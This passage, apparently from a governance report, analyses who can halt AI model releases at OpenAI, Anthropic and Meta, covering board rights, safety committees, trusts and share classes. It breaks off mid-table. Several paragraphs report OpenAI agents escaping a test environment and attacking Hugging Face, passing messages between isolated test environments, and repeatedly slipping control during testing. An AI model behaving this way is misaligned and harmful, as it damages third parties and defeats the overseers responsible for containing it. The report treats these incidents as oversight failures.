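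The employees could block Altman's dismissal, but they lacked the information to judge it. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and most employees presumably knew no more than he did. They also weren't independent. Most had a financial interest in keeping OpenAI intact, which made them willing to block a decision that threatened the company. That interest would not make them equally willing to block a profitable release that worried the safety staff.

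Microsoft and the employees also depended on each other. The subsidiary would have been nearly empty if the staff had stayed at OpenAI, and far fewer employees might have signed the letter without a job waiting for them. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so we can't know how many would have left, and people sign more readily when almost everyone around them is signing. The episode is strong evidence that a funder and a united workforce can together overturn a dismissal, but much weaker evidence that either could do so alone, or that they would act as forcefully over a three-month delay to a model.

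### Could a better-prepared board have won?

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had expected that firing Altman would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI. Sutskever agreed under oath that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

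On this reading, the board's right was sound but the directors used it badly. They failed the condition of timely information because they relied heavily on one executive's screenshots and did little to check them. They then gave potential allies almost nothing with which to defend the decision. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing. A better-prepared board could have interviewed the witnesses, found a successor who would stand by the decision, and published examples on the Friday.

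But the directors had a reason for secrecy. An inquiry would have meant questioning people who worked for Altman, and he would probably have heard about it. A more thorough inquiry would also have given him more time to stop them. Toner's seat was already in some danger. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever testified that he discussed her leaving the board with Altman and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the four votes to remove Altman would have become three out of six.

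Another problem for this reading is that the two insiders who knew the evidence best changed sides. Sutskever wrote the memo and Murati supplied most of its screenshots, yet both signed the employees' letter. Altman's defense had not persuaded either of them. Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati said she feared OpenAI would become unstable without Altman, according to Free Press Journal. A fuller explanation would not have eased those fears once the staff were ready to leave. It might have helped earlier by giving other employees a reason not to threaten to leave. Better preparation would probably have improved its chances, but the board would still have needed the support of either Microsoft or a large part of the staff before Friday noon.

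### A dispute about candor

WilmerHale also attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, and found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had a similar impression. He told colleagues in a November 19 email that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

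If that is right, the episode did not test whether the board could stop a training run or a release. The board also had the authority to order a halt, which would have been a smaller step than removing a popular chief executive. Employees who would resign over Altman's removal might have accepted a few more months of testing. A board could explain a failed safety test more easily than a long history of misleading remarks.

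The distinction is less clear than WilmerHale's wording suggests, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's account of a launch or a safety review lacks the information it needs to use its other rights. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Schizer testified that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about it, as Musk's lawyers alleged, a board could not accept this even if the model proved safe. A board also enforces its demands for information through the threat of dismissal, which OpenAI executives had less reason to fear after November 2023.

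The board might not have won over the people who defeated this decision even if it had openly acted on safety grounds, for example by halting a model. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". According to Fan and Nguyen, the employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety.

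## What can OpenAI's nonprofit stop, and what has it stopped?

The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 governed all of OpenAI, including its business. A restructuring completed on October 28, 2025, narrowed the nonprofit's rights. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models.

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have let the new company run the business while the nonprofit gave out grants. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, and each obtained written commitments before agreeing not to object. OpenAI's commitments to California are in its memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office (2025). Its commitments to Delaware are largely the same, judging by the summary in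 the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the final deal as much better than the December 2024 plan but much worse than the old structure, under which the nonprofit could manage the whole business. The statement comes from campaigners who had fought that plan, including a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups.

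### Power over directors

The Foundation owns the PBC's Class N stock, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a shared power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the common equity when the restructuring closed. If votes are proportional to shareholdings, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would take about 90% of the remaining votes. Investors can therefore remove a director they find too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

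The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its governance guidelines or the mission in its charter, agree to sell the company or material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote for directors, with exceptions for some Class B common stock, and to change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up.

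### The mission-only rule

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests and other interests. On safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission. Directors therefore don't have to justify lost revenue when they vote to hold back a model, and they can't use revenue to defend a vote to release one.

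OpenAI's mission, to make artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, does not mention safety. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that this omission will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believes this could vote for an early release based on the mission alone.

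The mission can reasonably be read to include safety. The Delaware Department of Justice describes it as including the safe development and distribution of the technology, and the PBC has agreed to follow the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include long-term safety. Even on that reading, the rule only removes profit as a reason for taking a risk. It doesn't specify how much risk directors may accept, and it doesn't clearly apply to decisions that affect safety indirectly, such as what OpenAI lobbies for.

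### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation exercises its most direct power through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. The board set out the committee's current authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. By late 2025, Altman was no longer a member. The chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

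Under the California memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore stop a model that passes every test in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board.

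The PBC and the Foundation also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has published neither this contract nor the 2024 consent, so outsiders can't tell whether a release waits for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters a great deal when the committee is short of time.

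### What the rights leave out

| Decision | The Foundation's stated right | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | None | The PBC's board can approve any budget; the Foundation's remedy is to replace directors |
| Division of computing power | A claim to the resources it reasonably needs for its own mission | No minimum share for the PBC's safety research |
| Start or continuation of a training run | SSC oversight of safety in model development, and approval of actions relating to safety and security | Whether starting or enlarging a run is such an action |
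| Release | The SSC can halt it | How early the committee hears of a launch, and how long it has to decide |

The Foundation can block the sale of a large data center but has no stated right to block the purchase of one. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum. The contract does not obviously fall under any of the actions that need the Foundation's consent. Contracts of this size can commit the PBC to a pace of development long before the committee has a model to examine.

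The memorandum gives the Foundation one form of control over resources. The PBC must supply, free of charge, the staff, models, technology and other support that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what that includes. The board could use this right to obtain a team of testers for the SSC. It would be much harder to argue that the Foundation "reasonably requires" the PBC to double its own spending on safety research.

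The committee's power over training runs is the least clear. The word "development" in its mandate suggests that it can intervene before a model is finished, and its approval right covers safety-related actions without limiting them to releases. But halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum names, and OpenAI could argue from the words "up to and including" that stopping a training run, which may cost more, exceeds the committee's powers. The committee could answer that a smaller run or a pause for tests is an ordinary way of reducing risk. The memorandum doesn't limit the size of a run or require the committee to approve one.

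### What the committee has delayed

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

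Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. He gave it under oath and was in a position to know. He was also a director of an organization accused of abandoning its mission, so he had a reason to describe its oversight favorably. In the quoted testimony, he does not name the models or say how long the delays were or why they happened. One or both requests may predate the restructuring, since the committee had existed for almost a year and a half by then.

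The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Executives may accept that the committee has the last word, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that did the company little harm. Holding up a launch for a week to see missing test results would show that the committee reads the file rather than rubber-stamping it, but not that it could keep a finished product off the market for six months.

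OpenAI began rolling out a much more sensitive model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, after deciding that the model had critical capabilities for cyberattacks. Drawing on coverage by the technology news site TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. The committee presumably allowed the rollout, but how closely it examined the model and whether it demanded changes are not public.

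### The campaigners' findings and OpenAI's answers

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later Not For Private Gain published a review of how OpenAI was keeping its promises to the attorneys general. Its signatories work for the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They openly oppose the restructuring but credited OpenAI where they thought it had complied, including on the committee's power to halt releases.

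The campaigners' main complaint about the structure was that nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. A director who has just approved a launch schedule for the PBC may then have to judge it for the Foundation. The campaigners had argued in 2025 that if these directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power over board seats mostly protects the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

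The committee consisted of part-time directors. The campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive. OpenAI had not disclosed how it defined "safety and security", so the reach of the mission-only rule and the approval right was unknown. The campaigners also did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

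According to the campaigners' report, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI also said publicly that it was strengthening its controls on agents and spending significantly more on catching and stopping dangerous behavior. But OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents, according to Сизов. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then.

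At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff working on AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was asked only about research, so his answer doesn't prove that the committee lacks help with oversight. PBC employees may prepare its papers, for example, but the managers whose launches the committee reviews would control those employees' pay and promotion.

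The Foundation's board has the right to demand staff for the committee from the PBC, and its decision would be final. If the committee has no staff of its own, the board most likely has not asked for any or does not think they are needed. Almost all the Foundation directors who would make the demand also sit on the PBC's board, which would have to meet it.

### The record to December 2026

The attorneys general had given the Foundation a year to name a second director who would not sit on the PBC's board. It named Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

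In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers could help by slowing down where necessary. He also said he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took the issue, and asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they could verify.

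*OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum because only two of the eleven directors now sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. That is fair for the whole board, but on a committee of about five, a second member with no PBC seat and years of technical experience could considerably change the questions managers have to answer.

The PBC also promised to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026 and appears to have published none by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late. Without one, the public has no official account of when the committee used its powers or what staff it has.

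A stock market listing could put new pressure on the Foundation's rights. In July 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering listing in 2027. By September, *Self-generated prompts & deception* (Financial Express) described the listing as delayed. The campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its rights after the listing.

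The rights attached to the Class N stock are fairly secure, because the PBC cannot weaken them without the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees. The SSC's approval right depends on the unpublished contract, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether that contract ends when the company lists, as many investors' agreements do. Selling new shares would also reduce the Foundation's percentage stake. If it fell to 15%, the other stockholders would need about 78% of their votes to remove a PBC director, compared with 90% at the time of the restructuring.

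Musk lost his lawsuit (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*), which left all of this in place. Because the jury found that he had sued too late, the verdict did not settle whether the restructuring was faithful to OpenAI's charitable purpose or whether the Foundation's control is strong enough to protect that purpose.

### Does the committee have an effective veto?

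Kolter has broad formal access to *timely information*. He can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives what the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. But he has no stated right to information that managers keep from the PBC's board or fail to recognize as important. As early as May 2026, OpenAI staff had noticed agents passing messages between supposedly separate test environments but didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI also took about a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

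California sued the Foundation and the PBC over the attack in November. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the company began letting in outside assessors, also in November. Four organizations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could give the committee information that does not depend on management, if their findings reach it in time. For now, the committee probably meets this condition for releases, which it can delay until the data arrive, but not for what happens during training and testing.

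The committee's scope has the same weakness. It clearly covers public releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased ones, so a halt on releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee would have needed to stop or restrict an internal test. The memorandum's reference to model development supports such a power, but there is no public example of the committee using it.

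*Independence* is mixed. If the membership has otherwise stayed the same, three of the committee's five members also sit on the PBC's board, and they could outvote Kolter and Christiano if the committee decides by majority. One of the three is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform Poe. *OpenAI Report Card* also names him among the OpenAI insiders who held shares in Cerebras. But D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 despite commercial ties, so we can't infer from them how he would vote on a dangerous model.

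Kolter and Christiano also face some financial pressure. The Foundation's shares in the PBC were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and they fund its charitable work. The Foundation will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this rewards speed. The reward goes to the charity rather than to the directors personally, so it is a weaker temptation than owning stock, but a director who wants to use the money to cure diseases may still be tempted.

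Whether the veto can survive retaliation is unknown. Neither the PBC's executives nor its investors can remove anyone from the Foundation's board. The likelier threat is the board itself, which could ordinarily change the committee's members or rewrite its mandate by majority vote. The Foundation must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the state's permission.

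Delaying one model also gives employees less reason to revolt than firing a popular chief executive. But the restructuring did not remove the threat of a mass departure, which defeated the board in 2023. If a halt lasted long enough to endanger a funding round or the listing, employees with shares would again have a financial reason to fight it, and nothing in the memorandum would stop them from threatening to leave.

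## Who controls Anthropic now that it is listed?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. Its seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, which they gained when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The LTBT depends on the directors to refuse a release or pay for more testing. It has no publicly known right to halt a model itself, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can do so through a committee of its board.

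### The trust before the listing

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, at the close of a funding round, and gave it a new class of stock, Class T. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose when a decision could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of a later appointment.

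At first the trust could elect only some of the directors, and it was due to gain a majority by 2027. By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven board seats.

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this third option a failsafe against the trustees, and explained that the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

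Critics focused on the failsafe, which let a supermajority of stockholders abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, argues that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The trust agreement was secret, so outsiders did not know how large the supermajority had to be. If two thirds of the votes were enough, a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust, and trustees who expected this might never use their power. If the threshold were 95%, almost all stockholders would have to turn against the trustees.

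According to a software-generated fact check from March 2026 on Longterm Wiki, the general threshold in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation rose to 85% in November 2024, with a separate 75% threshold for the founders' voting common stock. Some of these details may be wrong, but if the general threshold was 85%, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked that route. That would make a takeover by a few investors much less likely than the 2024 essay suggested.

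Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026, before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 7, 2026), loops reported that the amended version had no provision letting other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. The trust agreement was still unpublished, but loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. A voting agreement between the trust and other parties, also secret, may have restricted which directors the trust elected.

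### Five classes of shares

The listing added a new center of power. The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no special share for the founders, but a later draft added one, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on October 26, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share of profits |
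|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes most directors; generally no vote on other matters | None |

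General votes cover matters put to stockholders as a whole, such as mergers and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders now have enough votes to choose all three.

Amazon has a larger financial interest in Anthropic than the seven founders combined, but its Class N shares give it no say in a contested director election. It owned 1.92 billion of these shares before the listing and was due to hold about 14.7% of the company afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The founders together own about 10%, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting Class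 A shares.

### How four founders can carry a vote

Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A simple majority normally decides, so any four members can direct 50.1% of the general votes, though some decisions need a larger majority.

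The founders also vote their own Class A shares individually. After the listing, each founder's shares carry 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the vote (50.1% plus 11.2%). If they split four to three, the four still have 56.5%, so the other three would lose even with the support of every other shareholder.

Issuing more shares does not reduce the Class F share's voting power, because its number of votes adjusts to keep its proportion constant, according to the account of the final prospectus in Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares and the founders bought none, each founder's personal vote would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

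If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, provided there is a quorum. For example, if one founder abstains, the other six divide evenly, and Class A holders vote 70% to 30% for a proposal, the Class F votes divide the same way and the proposal passes with 70% overall. Other shareholders therefore have much more influence in a deadlock than they normally do, although the founders still cast about 22% of the Class A votes.

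According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and keep their vote in Founder LLC. For a founder with about 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be worth roughly $400 million at the offer price of $83. If all seven reduced their holdings that far, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control its general votes. They could therefore fulfill their non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares without losing control.

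Class F has no expiry date, but it starts to wind down if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes back the share 450 days later, without paying for it. The special votes would therefore end about 18 months after the number fell below three. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end them.

Class A holders would then decide general votes by themselves. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow an investor trying to replace the shareholder-elected directors. The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board as long as its Class T share remained in place.

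### Who can overrule the trust now?

Class A investors cannot outvote the trust over its directors, because they have no vote on those seats, and they cannot outvote the founders on general matters. Two days after Anthropic filed its public prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, October 28, 2026) concluded that the founders could overrule the trust "with the employees". This is the most specific public reading of the prospectus on this point, and other accounts are consistent with it. In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) relayed a report that employees would receive a special class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some issues. That class became Class E, which has no claim on profits and votes only on limited matters.

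Mowshowitz's reading is compatible with the October 7 analysis, which covered an older certificate, from before the founders received Class F and the employees received Class E. The certificate is also separate from the trust agreement. The certificate gives the Class T share its rights over the board, while the trust agreement sets rules for the trustees who hold that share. Shareholders would ordinarily need the trustees' approval to remove the Class T share's rights. But if founders and employees could rewrite the trust agreement, they might appoint new trustees, who could then consent to changing the certificate.

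Founders and employees together can therefore probably amend or remove the trust, but the founders probably cannot do so without the employees. "Overrule" could also mean something narrower, such as reversing the trust's choice of a director. The trustees could then choose another candidate, whereas replacing the trustees themselves could end their resistance.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock to someone with no commitment to the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to The Standard. This protection is limited because the duty to balance profit against that purpose is lenient, and a hostile holder could elect directors inclined to exploit that leniency.

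### The board makes the decisions

The founders' share carries no vote on whether to release a model. The table describes the case where the board has all seven members and has delegated release decisions to the chief executive in the usual way.

| Decision | Formal decider | What the trust can do | What the founders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | The chief executive, subject to the board | Replace directors who allow it | Shape the decision as executives; Class F has no vote on it |
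| Safety budget | The board, on management's plan | Replace directors who approve too little | Draft the plan as executives; Class F has no vote on it |
| Removal of the chief executive | The board | Elect four directors willing to dismiss him | Elect three directors who oppose it; probably overrule the trust if employees agree |
| Merger | The board proposes it and shareholders vote | Replace directors who propose it | Approve or defeat it in the shareholder vote |

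With four directors who agree with it, the trust could control the first three decisions and stop the board from proposing a merger. As the only holder of its class of shares, it should also be able to replace its directors without waiting for an annual meeting, unless Anthropic's charter prevents this. But the trustees do not run day-to-day operations, and they may not learn about an unsafe release in time. Before the listing, the certificate required Anthropic to notify them in advance of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Trustees would not learn much about a launch to customers from a notice of a model transfer.

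The founders know far more about everyday decisions because most of them manage parts of the company. Brown is the chief compute officer, Kaplan is the chief science officer, McCandlish is the chief architect, and Olah leads research on how models work internally. Even without Class F, these jobs would give the founders considerable real authority over training and how computing power is divided.

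Before the listing, the trust had the right to fill four board seats but did not have a working majority. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the outcome if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the others had voted to release it. The trustees may have had good reasons for a slow search, but leaving the seat empty let management keep the deciding vote for at least four months.

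### Could the trust remove Dario Amodei?

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. But they can elect directors who will, and four of the seven directors could dismiss Amodei.

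Making the dismissal last would be harder. At OpenAI, the employees had no formal right to reinstate Altman, so they had to threaten to resign. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could join the founders in a legal challenge to the trust's power. That might do less damage than a mass resignation, but it would make a dismissal easier to reverse, because the staff would not have to leave.

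Employees might support the trustees over the founders if Amodei had hidden a serious failure, because many may have joined Anthropic for its stated commitment to safety. That support could protect the trustees. But managers control employees' promotion and pay, and many employees own shares that would lose value if a fight over control damaged the company. Before acting against a popular chief executive, the trustees would probably need to give employees evidence, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

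No public record shows the trust opposing Anthropic's management over a model, a budget or an appointment, though trustees may have changed plans privately. The creation of Class F is more informative, because the board had to propose it before shareholders could vote. If the trust still had an empty seat, its three directors made up half the board, and Amodei could hardly have broken a tie over a share that benefited him. The three could probably have blocked the change if they had all opposed it. They may have thought founder control would protect the mission, or seen no realistic way to refuse shortly before a listing.

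### What the trustees and directors know

Anthropic describes the trust as a body of five people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic emphasized his background in law, governance and international affairs. Mowshowitz judged in October 2026 that the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

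The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. The Standard's account of the prospectus mentions no power for the committee to halt a release. If the committee has no such power, its two members would have to persuade at least two other directors on a full board to halt one. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and the lead independent director, also owed his seat to the trust.

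*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post about Anthropic, complains that at least one director chosen by the trust had no visible focus on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). This criticism matters most when managers and safety researchers disagree about technical evidence. Narasimhan's experience as a pharmaceutical executive may be more useful than the critics allow, since drug companies routinely hold back products until trials are complete. But he would still need expert help to judge whether an AI model is hiding what it can do.

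The directors also have less financial independence than the trustees. Hastings held 9,410 Anthropic shares as restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A donor-advised fund he established (a charitable account whose donor recommends grants) expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock. Money in such a fund must go to charity, so this holding would tempt a director less than a personal stake of the same size, but it would still give him a reason to care about the share price. If the trustees notice that a director's judgment seems compromised, the trust can replace that director.

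Founders also have a say in who joins the board. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the company's directors, which exempts Anthropic from the rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the executives the trust oversees, on that committee. She cannot choose the directors the trust elects, but she could influence whom the trustees consider by helping to recruit candidates.

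### Protection from investors and power over the trust

Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company warns in its prospectus that this arrangement may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Without Class F, the founders would have about 22% of the general votes through their own shares, and outside investors could elect all three directors whom the trust does not choose. Those three would be a minority, but they could push for faster releases and pressure the other directors. Shareholders also have a strong reason to demand revenue, because Anthropic has about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power.

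Founder control may even help the trust. The main fear in 2024 was that investors would abolish the trust after it cost them money. If changing the trust now requires the founders' agreement, they can protect the trustees by refusing. They can also defeat a hostile merger and shareholder proposals to weaken Anthropic's safety commitments. A founder who has given away most of their shares might accept a long delay more readily than a fund manager whose clients expect returns.

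The danger is that the trust must also oversee the founders. Two of them are siblings who hold the company's most senior jobs, all seven previously worked together at OpenAI, and the listing valued their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion. If the founders wrongly judged a model safe, investors could not remove the directors the founders had elected, and the trustees would know that trying to override the founders might lead to a campaign to replace them as trustees. Dividing Class F among seven people makes it harder for one person to take control, but offers little protection if they all make the same mistake.

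The founders' share therefore protects the trust if investors want faster growth and the founders resist, but weakens it if the founders want to proceed and the trustees object. Anthropic could reduce this weakness by publishing what the trustees learn before major decisions, explaining any objections they make, and letting them get technical advice from people who do not report to the founders.

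## What changes when a founder or a parent company holds all the authority?

Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who refuse him. Google owns Google DeepMind, so DeepMind's leaders would have to refuse their own employer. Staff at all three can test models and object to a launch, but they would also be objecting to their employers.

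Investors often accept founder control. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor cited in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not be the reason, since the most promising companies are the ones that can demand it.

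### What Meta's shareholders can and cannot pass

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, held 60.8% of the votes on April 1, 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He owns nearly all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one. His economic interest in the company is only about 13%, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

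When all the shares vote together, everyone else has 39.2% of the votes, so outside shareholders can't pass anything Zuckerberg opposes or unseat a director he supports. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders withheld about 859 million votes from John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor. Assuming Zuckerberg voted all his shares for Elkann, that was about 55% of the other votes, but Elkann kept his seat.

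Shareholders also submitted ten proposals. The board opposed all of them, and all ten failed. The table shows five, with the support that corpgov reported in *Meta AGM Results* in the middle column. The last column is an estimate from the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), assuming that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against each proposal.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg's shares |
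|---|---|---|
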